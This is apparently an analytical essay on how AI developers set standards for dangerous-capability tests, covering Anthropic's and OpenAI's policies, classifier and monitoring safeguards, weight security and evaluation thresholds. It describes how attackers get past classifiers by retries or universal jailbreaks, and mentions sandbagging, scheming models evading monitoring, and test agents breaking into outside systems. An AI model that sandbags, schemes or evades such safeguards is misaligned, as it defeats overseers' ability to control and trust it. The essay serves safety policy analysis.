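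The trial doesn't prove that Anthropic's precaution was a false alarm, chiefly because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or did nothing should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40 per cent after learning that the trial found no significant difference. For someone who thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, the chance of a tripling would be a little over 20 per cent. By a rough calculation, detecting a doubling reliably would have taken about 440 people in each group and more than 130,000 hours of participants' time.

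The trial also didn't test what Anthropic had to judge. Participants could switch between companies' models, so the result doesn't measure Opus 4. They were ordinary novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". However, participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, which made the task easier than it would be in real life.

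Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and an interval that extends to 2.62 doesn't rule out a substantial effect either. How reassuring that figure is depends on how much help counts as dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should worry researchers. The trial's estimate is well below that, but it can't exclude a twofold improvement. The 2.62 isn't comparable with the multiplier of 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its own limit, because that limit applied to scores for written plans and the trial measured rates of success in the lab.

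The trial does support the critics' narrower point that scores on biology questions overstate how much a model helps novices in practice. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A developer that treats a model as dangerous because it beats experts on such questions will probably get false positives, at least until novices get better at using the models or the models get better at helping them.

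### When a false alarm is worth its price

Defenders of strict standards don't need to deny any of this. A false positive is a cost, and it may be worth paying if it prevents a larger one. The simplest version of the argument is a break-even rule, by which a developer should act when

$$p\times L > C$$

where *p* is the probability that the model has the capability, *L* is the loss that acting would avoid if it does, and *C* is the cost of acting. The break-even probability is *C* divided by *L*.

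For example, suppose safeguards for one model would cost $10 million, including the cost of refusing legitimate users. Suppose also that the capability, if the model has it, would add a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and that the safeguards would stop half of such attacks. If the model has the capability, the safeguards would avoid an expected loss of $500 million, so the developer should use them if it thinks the probability of the capability is above 2 per cent. At exactly 2 per cent, the developer would break even with 49 false alarms for every true one.

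The rule doesn't always favour precaution. If the capability added only a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same attack, the break-even probability would be 20 per cent. If the safeguards also stopped only a tenth of attacks, it would be 100 per cent.

People disagree about how much safeguards stop. One critic, replying to Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, guessed that about ten hours of work would get past the safeguards of basically any model, which would barely delay someone serious about building a weapon. The critic said they had thought about the question for only about five hours.

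The burden of acting also depends on the threshold. Anthropic says it put the safeguards for its lower biological threshold in place at reasonable cost, but that those it had planned for higher thresholds might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. By the break-even rule, a developer should therefore accept false positives more readily at the lower thresholds, where precautions are easier to take. At the higher ones, a false positive could stop a company's work, so it makes sense to spend much more on tests that reduce false positives.

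A break-even rule also avoids a problem with the simpler advice to play safe when in doubt. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong demand for precaution gives no direction, because every option, including doing nothing, carries risks. Holding back a model that is good at finding security flaws also keeps it from the people who would repair them. The break-even rule includes that loss in *C*.

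#### How much worse is a missed danger?

Kaur works out what the same reasoning implies for the size of a test. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer should release only when the probability of danger is below about 1 per cent. The amount of testing needed depends on how likely the developer thought danger was before testing. The table below shows how many prompts a developer needs to test, without getting a harmful answer, before release. The figures are for a dangerous model that gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one that does so for 0.5 per cent.

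| Probability of danger before testing | Missed danger 10 times as costly | 100 times as costly | 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 10% | 21 | 478 | 936 |
| 1% | 0 | 2 | 460 |

Two people who agree that a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay could still disagree about whether a test needs 915 prompts or two, because before testing they had different estimates of how likely the model was to be dangerous. This probably explains much of the disagreement over strict standards. Someone who thinks current models are almost certainly harmless will regard most tests as wasteful, while someone who thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not will find the same tests inadequate. The first view is easier to defend for a small model than for one whose predecessor was already close to a threshold.

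The starting probability that a model is dangerous matters less as the stakes rise. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that studies of how much AI helps people cause harm should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is "more costly than a false alarm". It calls for studies to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. But it also warns that repeating a full human study too often could stall evaluation and leave policy makers dealing with last year's risks. It suggests using benchmark scores to forecast how much help a new model would give, and running human trials only as spot checks and on models whose forecast exceeds a limit.

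People who make such decisions don't always weigh the two errors correctly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving harmful drugs relative to failing to approve good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. A government body that licensed AI models might be overcautious for the same reason. A company has the opposite incentive, because it earns money from releasing a model while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If it applied the break-even rule to its own profits and losses, it would act too late. That is a reason for an outsider to set *L*, though an outsider may not be neutral either.

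### A probability that nobody can measure

The break-even rule requires a probability that the model has the dangerous capability, and developers have no reliable way to get one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a developer could be in Goemans and colleagues' inability argument for hacking. They took a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each to be 95 per cent confident in the fragment. With 95 per cent confidence in each, its confidence in the fragment would be about 70 per cent.

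Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach very high confidence, especially where the argument depends on judgements about future events, and they expect this to be harder still for a complete safety case. Their results apply to an argument in which every part is necessary and independent of the others. Several arguments for the same claim could support each other, so that the claim could survive if one of them failed. They also found that trying to estimate the probabilities can improve a safety case even when the estimates aren't credible. They tried using several language models as a panel of experts, which at least makes the estimates easier to reproduce.

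Their calculation suggests that the complaint about compounded margins is incomplete, because doubts compound as well. A developer that accepts a small doubt at every step can end up with much less confidence than it thinks, which supports requiring strong evidence at each step. But if nobody can reach 95 per cent confidence in even a fragment of the argument, a standard that requires it for the whole will reject almost every inability claim, including true ones.

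A 30 per cent doubt about an argument implies a less than 30 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, because the model may be harmless even if the argument is faulty. A developer that uses its doubt as *p* in the break-even rule will overstate the case for acting, perhaps by a great deal.

In many cases, though, a developer only needs to know whether the probability that the model has the capability is above or below the break-even point. If the break-even probability is 2 per cent and reasonable estimates run from 5 to 40 per cent, the developer should act without trying to settle the exact figure. If the estimates run from 0.5 to 10 per cent, further testing could change the decision.

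### Crying wolf

The simplest break-even rule treats each decision separately, so it leaves out how repeated alarms affect the people who hear them. Suppose that 5 in every 100 models tested are dangerous, that the tests always catch them, and that the other 95 each have the 0.1 per cent success rates from the ten-task example. If the testers allow no successes, about 90 harmless models will set off the alarm along with the 5 dangerous ones, so only one alarm in 19 will be true. If they allow two successes in 628 attempts, about 22 harmless models will set it off, and nearly one alarm in five will be true. An outsider who knew about the first rule would be right to pay little attention to its alarms, since almost every model sets them off.

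Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if Anthropic alone paused its work to raise an alarm in today's political climate, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist". He expects other developers would take advantage of the pause and might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances.

The break-even rule can include lost credibility as part of the cost. If governments' response to a later, true alarm would avoid an expected 500 million dollars of harm, and each false alarm made them one percentage point less likely to respond, then each false alarm would cost 5 million dollars. In the example where safeguards cost 10 million dollars and avoid a loss of 500 million, this would raise the break-even probability from 2 to about 3 per cent, which would rarely change a decision. The effect would be much larger if a few false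 alarms made governments stop responding, and nobody has measured how quickly that happens. Some alarms are also true. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in hacking for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical.

Karnofsky's warning was about a public pause, and a precautionary classification usually draws much less attention. Anthropic could add classifiers to Opus 4 without persuading any government that the model was dangerous, and most of its customers had no reason to ask about biological weapons. Companies can limit the damage to their credibility by stating exactly what they know. A company that says "We can't rule this out" has nothing to retract if the model later proves harmless, unlike one that announced that the model was dangerous.

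A developer can also lose credibility by relaxing a strict rule that it encouraged people to rely on. The critic who doubted Anthropic's safeguards was angrier that the company loosened its policy in 2026, saying that employees had repeatedly described it as binding. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but the critic still considered the change a broken promise.

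## Moving the argument from the weights to the deployment

A developer that treats its model as dangerous, even as a precaution, can no longer argue that the model is unable to do harm, so it needs another reason for offering the model to customers. Usually, the developer grants that the model may have the capability and argues that people who would misuse it can't access it. Anthropic had to do this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published a report on its safeguards.

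For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends a "strong argument" that has to cover theft of the weights as well as use of the developer's products. Unlike an inability argument, which depends on facts about the model, this argument depends mostly on facts about the company, such as how it vets customers and secures its computers, and many of those can change after release.

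### The argument step by step

The argument has five parts:

1. The model may have the dangerous capability.
2. The developer limits who can use the model without full safeguards.
3. Classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers, block attempts at misuse.
4. Monitoring catches what the classifiers miss, and the developer responds in time.
5. Nobody can take the weights.

A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability doesn't have to prove that the model lacks it, but still has to say what the model could help with and whom it could help. Classifiers block only the topics their designers specify, so a red team has to list the ways of causing harm. The developer also has to know how skilled the likely attackers are. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get past reliably. Capability tests are still useful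 because they help the developer decide how strong the safeguards must be.

Most customers get the model with every safeguard on, but some, such as vaccine researchers, may need a few relaxed. Under a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024, staff would vet these customers for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. To support a safety argument, a developer needs records of who holds exemptions and what each one permits, and evidence that outsiders can't easily take over an exempt account. It also needs to know that partners who sell the model on their own platforms run the same classifiers.

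Classifiers on the output side update their score as the model writes, so they can cut off an answer partway through. They don't have to catch every dangerous request, because someone building a weapon needs many answers. Suppose that a project needs 20 dangerous answers, that the classifiers miss 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and that the attacker tries each question up to 50 times. If the tries are independent, the attacker gets all 20 answers with a probability of

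$$\left(1-0.95^{50}\right)^{20}\approx 0.20$$

An attacker who worked through the whole list would have about 350 requests blocked. If reviewers noticed only one blocked request in a hundred and then permanently banned the attacker, the chance of getting all 20 answers would fall to about 1 per cent. So classifiers that look weak on their own can work well with monitoring, provided that the attacker can't open another account.

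This calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on almost any question. An attacker with one can get all 20 answers while setting off few alarms. Red teams therefore look especially for universal jailbreaks, and a developer has to show that its red team is good at finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished building an automated system for this in October 2026. The system was meant to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic compared it with the bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, and concluded that the system had met this goal.

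Testing safeguards raises the same difficulty as testing capabilities. A failed attack on a classifier is weak evidence that the classifier is secure unless the testers are as good as the real attackers. Anthropic itself judged whether its system was good enough, and when it set the goal, it said it might later face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate.

Monitoring can be slower and more thorough than the classifiers, because the customer isn't waiting for it. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, a cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would then patch the jailbreak, retrain the classifiers or, in the meantime, change the model's instructions. The developer needs to show that it can do this before the harm occurs, for example by staging attacks and timing the response. A delay of several days might be acceptable in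 an argument about biology, if the attacker needs months of laboratory work, but not in one about hacking, where the attacker could use the model to break into a network that afternoon.

To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access, plant fake weights as bait for intruders and hire outsiders to attempt break-ins. It later put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but would need about three months at a megabit per second, which gives the company much longer to notice.

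Theft of the weights bypasses both the classifiers and the monitoring, so its risk adds to the risk of jailbreaks. If a developer faced a 1 per cent chance of a successful jailbreak campaign in a given year and a 3 per cent chance of theft, perfect classifiers would reduce the combined risk only from about 4 per cent to 3.

### Inability claims that remain

These safeguards are designed to stop people from misusing the model and are a poor defence against a model that causes harm on its own initiative. The AI Security Institute therefore says that an argument based on misuse safeguards must also show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

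Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this form. Its section on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then makes claims about how the models behave and how far monitoring and other controls would limit the damage if they misbehaved. One limitation Anthropic lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

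An inability claim of this kind is hard to test, because a model with covert capabilities might also sandbag. Anthropic faced a related difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model could not, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that its case didn't rest on the inability claim alone.

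Safeguards designed for one kind of attacker are enough only if the model can't help a more dangerous kind. For example, Anthropic's protections against novices are enough for a model such as Opus 5.5 only if the model is below the threshold for novel weapons. A developer that switches to a safeguards argument at a lower threshold therefore still needs strict tests, but it can concentrate them on higher thresholds and on the model's ability to act covertly.

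### What the safeguards have cost

Anthropic called the cost of its May 2025 safeguards reasonable, and Karnofsky has described the work they required. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap, and adapt those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints about blocked requests, decided on exemptions and worked with partners who offered the models elsewhere. These people reported to different managers, and many had other priorities.

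Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something like its policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that concentrating on theft of the weights may have led the company to neglect ordinary security measures that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. This supports the complaint that strict standards take people away from other safety work, although here the safeguards took up their time, not the capability tests.

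Some of the burden of using classifiers falls on legitimate users, whose harmless requests are sometimes blocked. Suppose that a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are serious attempts at misuse, and that the classifiers wrongly block one harmless request in a thousand. They would block about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or 1,000 for every serious attempt at misuse. These errors may also be concentrated in one field. If all the wrongly blocked requests were about biology, and biology made up 1 per cent of the total, one in ten biology requests would be blocked. A developer that reported only the overall rate would greatly understate the disruption to biologists.

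Restricting who can use a capability affects some people even more. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Other security teams could not use those abilities, even to find flaws in their own software.

The main sources on all these costs are the companies that bear them, which can have reasons to understate or overstate them. Anthropic wanted other developers to adopt similar safeguards, which gave it a reason to describe the cost as reasonable. But it was also explaining why it was giving up commitments to stronger safeguards, which gave it a reason to describe those as too costly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic by listing safety decisions that had cost the company a lot, including, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, "crazy aggressive bio filtering".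 Karnofsky's account is more useful than Anthropic's statement or Amodei's list because he admits doubts about work he had championed, but he doesn't say how much the work cost.

### Where safeguards can't replace a claim about the weights

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. This is broadly true when people can reach the model only through its developer's service.

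None of these safeguards works once a developer publishes the weights. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that open-weight models presumably can't meet the standard that Anthropic recommends for models able to help make known weapons. The developer of an open-weight model close to that threshold therefore has to show that the model lacks the capability or keep the weights private. OpenAI was in this position with gpt-oss. The critics' argument that strict testing pushes developers towards safeguards applies only to companies that keep their weights private.

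Stolen weights come without the safeguards too. In May 2025, Anthropic revised its policy so that the security standard for its lower biological threshold no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. But a thief could publish the weights, letting large numbers of people use them without safeguards. A developer that relies on this reasoning has to argue that thieves would keep the model to themselves, or accept the risk that they would publish it.

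Use inside the company is a third gap. Employees often work with models under fewer restrictions than customers do, and testers remove safeguards on purpose. Worst-case elicitation can create a version more dangerous than the one on sale. In 2026, AI agents undergoing tests broke into the systems of outside organisations. Classifiers on the public product would not have prevented these break-ins.

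Anthropic's policy addresses the problem at its highest threshold, where AI could take over or dramatically speed up AI research. There it recommends that a developer be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably have to divide up access and monitor its own staff, and would also have to account for the risk that someone modifies a model without permission.

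### When a positive verdict means a pause

A company can more easily admit that a model may be dangerous if it can add the required safeguards without stopping its work, as Anthropic could with Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy in force at the time implied much more demanding requirements at the next thresholds, which cover helping state weapons programmes and dramatically speeding up AI research. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its weights against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do that within two years other than pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross those thresholds within the same two years.

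A company in this position could avoid a pause by judging that its own model was below the threshold or that its own safeguards were good enough. It could also use an escape clause, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky wanted to remove the pressure this put on verdicts. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that the incentive to avoid a pause could lead to a misleading picture of the risk.

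None of this shows that any particular verdict was wrong, but a strict rule about what must follow from a positive result can create pressure to weaken the test. Outsiders who want honest tests can reduce this pressure by having someone who doesn't bear the consequences decide the verdict, or by making the consequences less severe.

### Risk reports instead of a promise to pause

Anthropic chose less severe consequences in its policy of February 2026, which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises at least its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to resist theft by states is now a recommendation to the industry. The company also dropped language implying that it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable.

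In place of these commitments, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. The reports must cover threats, capabilities and safeguards together and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If the company decides that industry-wide risk is high but carries on partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must say so and describe how it has warned the public and pressed for regulation. If that reasoning is a major factor in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

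Anthropic says it considered defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intention of the policy. Williams and Freund compare the remaining options. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and paused, but by its own reasoning it would then have been unable to do leading safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but it would then have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment and explaining why was better than either.

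They had first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, and they still have several concerns:

- Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a promise. A report that admits to high risk won't alarm people as much as a pause would.
- Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may weaken them without adding any reports of their own.
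- Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. An outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.
- If the trouble is that no company can afford to act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

Mowshowitz is more critical. Under the new policy, Anthropic itself decides whether its "strong argument" is strong enough, and he objects that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. He says he wouldn't trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments either. His most serious complaint is that nothing in the policy has to happen before a release, so a report may come too late to affect one. He also worries that Anthropic will no longer maintain the practical ability to pause.

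Anthropic shares part of this diagnosis. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Mowshowitz concedes that governments might abuse a veto over releases, and he doesn't think anyone has yet devised a process that people could trust. Karnofsky says outside review is still experimental, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage because a company can't easily argue in public about confidential details. He defends the lack of a gate by arguing that people write more honest reports when a finding of high risk doesn't automatically stop the company. Mowshowitz agrees that this makes honesty more likely, though he would still like more people to have a veto over large advances in capability.

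Some later events partly address the critics' concerns. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The company also stated more clearly that it could pause even when its policy didn't require it to. Mowshowitz notes that by October, METR had questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. Outsiders can scrutinize a company's reasoning when it is published, but METR couldn't have stopped a release if it had disagreed about the risk.

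Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic then voluntarily postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to strengthen its safety and security. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

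The delay is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding promise, but it is weaker evidence about what the company would do if it needed a year. Six weeks may be tolerable, while the pauses that Karnofsky thought the old policy would have required could have lasted years. The 18,000 fixes also show that a safeguards argument can depend heavily on unfinished work, since the company was relying on the security of its systems before it found those flaws.

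Amodei has also called for laws that would let regulators block both releases and internal training. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint about regulation. But Mowshowitz thought a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked earlier was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation.

### Whether the replacement is easier to prove

Moving the argument from the weights to the deployment helps a developer only if it can show that the safeguards work. One AI safety researcher has argued that companies probably can't do this either for sufficiently powerful models. The researcher imagines a company trying to show that the chance of its AI causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime is below 0.25 per cent. The researcher puts the chance of any leading company succeeding at less than 20 per cent if AI that outperforms the best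 human experts arrives within four years.

Security is one obstacle. The researcher thinks the company would have to protect its weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND, an American research organisation, calls this level of security SL5 and says that reaching it is "currently not possible". With a model that capable, the company also couldn't argue instead that a stolen copy would be harmless.

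The other obstacle is scheming, in which a model works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. The researcher thinks that even unusually favourable evidence might leave about a 3 per cent chance that a model was scheming. To bring the risk down to 0.25 per cent, the company would have to show that its other protections cut the remaining danger about twelvefold. The researcher sees a roughly 40 per cent chance that controls such as monitoring couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost the company could bear. Barrett and colleagues found a similar problem in inability arguments, where small doubts about each part added up to a large doubt about the whole.

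These estimates are one person's judgement, and they concern AI far more capable than the models whose safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI have documented. Stopping novices from getting help with known weapons is much easier, and a developer doesn't need 99.75 per cent confidence to justify releasing a model whose worst plausible harm is smaller. A safeguards argument may therefore be practical for today's models but fail for more capable ones.

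The researcher also accepts that a looser target, such as a 5 per cent risk, would be easier to meet, though it would probably still require the same level of security. A looser target would make inability claims easier to support too. A developer that finds safeguards easier to defend than inability should check that it holds both arguments to the same standard. If it requires the model's testers to match the best possible attacker but lets ordinary bounty hunters red-team the classifiers, the safeguards argument will look stronger partly because its tests were weaker.

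## Fitting the standard to the decision

When a test result is unclear, a developer can often change the verdict by changing the standard, so whoever judges the claim should set the standard before testing starts. Developers, regulators and researchers have used or proposed five kinds of standard. The right one depends mostly on what the developer wants to do with the model, and especially on whether the developer could reverse that decision later.

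### Five standards

Under an unlimited worst-case standard, a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability holds only if no amount of effort could give the model that capability. The best argument for this standard is that nobody has to guess who the attackers will be or what resources they will have. Such guesses are riskiest for models with published weights, which people may use for years with methods that don't exist yet. But no model worth testing could pass, so developers would have little reason to pay for good tests.

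When a developer tests against a realistic attacker with a stated budget, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, critics can argue that the budget was too small or that the team overlooked a method, and the team can run the test again. But a developer can choose a weak attacker, and even an honest choice goes out of date. If the same training cost half as much each year, a million dollars would buy in three years what eight million buys today. A developer that expects people to use its published weights for three years would then have to test with eight million to cover a million-dollar attacker.

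Some evaluation researchers prefer a probability limit. Testers would estimate the range of abilities that better methods and more money might bring out, and treat the model as capable if the upper 95 per cent bound of that range crosses the threshold. To estimate the range, they would record their spending on elicitation, measure how scores rose with it, and project the scores that ten or a hundred times as much would achieve. They could later check the projection against what happened. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and may draw on the past accuracy of similar assessments. A probability limit also gives testers a reason to measure carefully, because a narrower range is easier to fit below the threshold.

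Nobody knows whether gains from elicitation are predictable. Suppose a model can do 20-hour tasks and the threshold is 40 hours. If new elicitation methods have almost never multiplied task length by more than 1.8, the upper bound is 36 hours and the model passes. If they have sometimes multiplied it by 4.8, the bound is 96 hours and the model fails. With little data on past gains, testers could defend either figure.

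A comparison with available models measures the difference that a release would make. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* measures the difference a model makes to people's performance, using the same kind of multiplier that Anthropic used in its planning trial. If nobody could do the task without the model, the multiplier is infinite, and the paper reserves its highest level of scrutiny for that case. Wallace and colleagues relied more on comparisons for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do little after publishing the weights. That seems at least as good a reason to look at the absolute level of danger.

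The main weakness of comparisons is the gradual drift that Wallace and colleagues warned about. If every release could be 5 per cent more capable than the best model available, 15 releases would double capability without anyone breaking the rule. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* limits this drift. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a reference model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and nothing else suggests more risk. The reference must have gone through a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, so a model that skipped the full assessment because of one comparison can't become the reference for the next. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Some doubt remains about older reference models, which may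 never have been thoroughly tested.

The last option is a provisional precaution, in which the developer treats the model as dangerous until a set date and names the test that will confirm or lift the classification. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-6 Astra, when it suspected for 25 days that the model was Critical before more tests confirmed it. A developer can take this precaution quickly, without proving anything first.

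Without a date, though, a provisional precaution can become permanent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing. If that applied to everything the company ran, 25 days of precaution would use as much extra computing as five days of ordinary work, and nine months would use as much as 54 days. There is also no clear example of Anthropic or OpenAI retesting and lifting a precaution it has taken since 2025. A developer should therefore decide in advance what happens if the test is inconclusive on the set date. Letting the precaution lapse would reward the developer for running a weak test, while continuing it would give the developer a reason to run a good one.

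### The case for keeping the strictest

The unlimited worst case is the only one of these standards that gives the company being judged no chance to make a choice in its own favor. Under the others, someone has to pick the attacker, the forecast, the reference model or the date, and that is usually the party that gains from a pass. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains its own thresholds just as one of its models neared the highest of them, though the new version may well be stricter.

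*The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the head of a technical safety group at Anthropic, proposes judging such rules by what it calls the LeCun Test. A policy passes if another developer that adopted it would still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone could see, even with someone in charge who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. One writer on company policies concluded later in 2024 that nobody knew how to pass the test without being extremely conservative.

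Anthropic currently publishes its reasoning and judges for itself whether the argument is strong enough. This approach relies mainly on the second half of the test. A sceptic could write a weak risk report, but outsiders could read it.

A commenter on *The Checklist* described how a flexible standard might fail. If a model did something alarming in a test, employees would disagree about whether the result showed real danger or was a fluke. The commenter expected Anthropic to keep building larger models unless the evidence was unequivocal, because a long enough pause could put the company out of business.

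This is a good argument against letting a developer judge its own results, but a weaker one for the unlimited standard, because an unwilling company can evade that standard too. A sceptic could order two weeks of half-hearted fine-tuning, report no successes and call it worst-case elicitation. Outsiders would struggle to tell that the testers hadn't really tried. They could more easily check the testing against a list that fixed the tasks, the minimum budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule in advance. The list would need regular updates, and *The Checklist* warns that too much detail too early can commit a company to costly busywork.

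Outside evaluators can take some of the choices away from the developer. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers to use them unless the model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as a possible source of extra uncertainty. This rule is sensible, but the developer still decides how much uncertainty to add.

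A standard that all companies shared would also reduce the temptation, because a careful company would lose less ground to the others. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed common capability limits, with each company proving that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes one. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next words of a text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Perplexity might show when a model needs closer testing, but it couldn't support an inability claim, because it misses those reasoning gains, which are among the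 main things that elicitation brings out.

### Matching standards to decisions

The table below pairs four decisions with the standards that fit them best. The pairings are a judgement, based mainly on what the developer could still do if it turned out to be wrong.

| Decision | Whose effort to match | Standard that fits | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The best-funded group likely to retrain the model during the years people will use it | A generous stated budget, plus a probability limit for later methods | Keep the weights private |
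| Serving the model through an interface | Customers with good prompts, tools and jailbreaks | A stated budget without access to the weights, plus a separate argument about theft | Add safeguards, with a date and a test for lifting them |
| Offering fine-tuning | Customers who bring their own training data | A stated budget equal to the most that the service allows | Sell only to vetted customers, or screen their data |
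| Internal use | The model itself, and staff with full access | A provisional precaution from the start | Keep the model isolated and monitored |

Publishing a model's weights calls for the most demanding test because the developer can't undo it. For the same reason, a provisional precaution is useful only before publication. A comparison with models already released can support the decision to publish, but it shouldn't be the only argument, because the baseline drifts from one release to the next.

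A developer that sells fine-tuning has the unusual advantage of setting the attacker's limits itself. If its service limits how much data and computing customers can use, testers can train the model through the same service up to those limits. They should also allow for customers who open several accounts.

A developer can't finish testing a model before any internal use, because employees have to run the model to test it. It is safest to assume that a new frontier model has the abilities in question until the results show otherwise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a version of this approach, with separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to employees and from employees to the public. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation, because it can't yet depend on the model to behave well. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access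 and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment.

Not every model needs a full assessment. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker explains that the Code's comparison clause lets a thorough assessment of the largest of several related models count for much of the assessment of the others, if the company applies similar safeguards to them.

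### Trying the standard on known models

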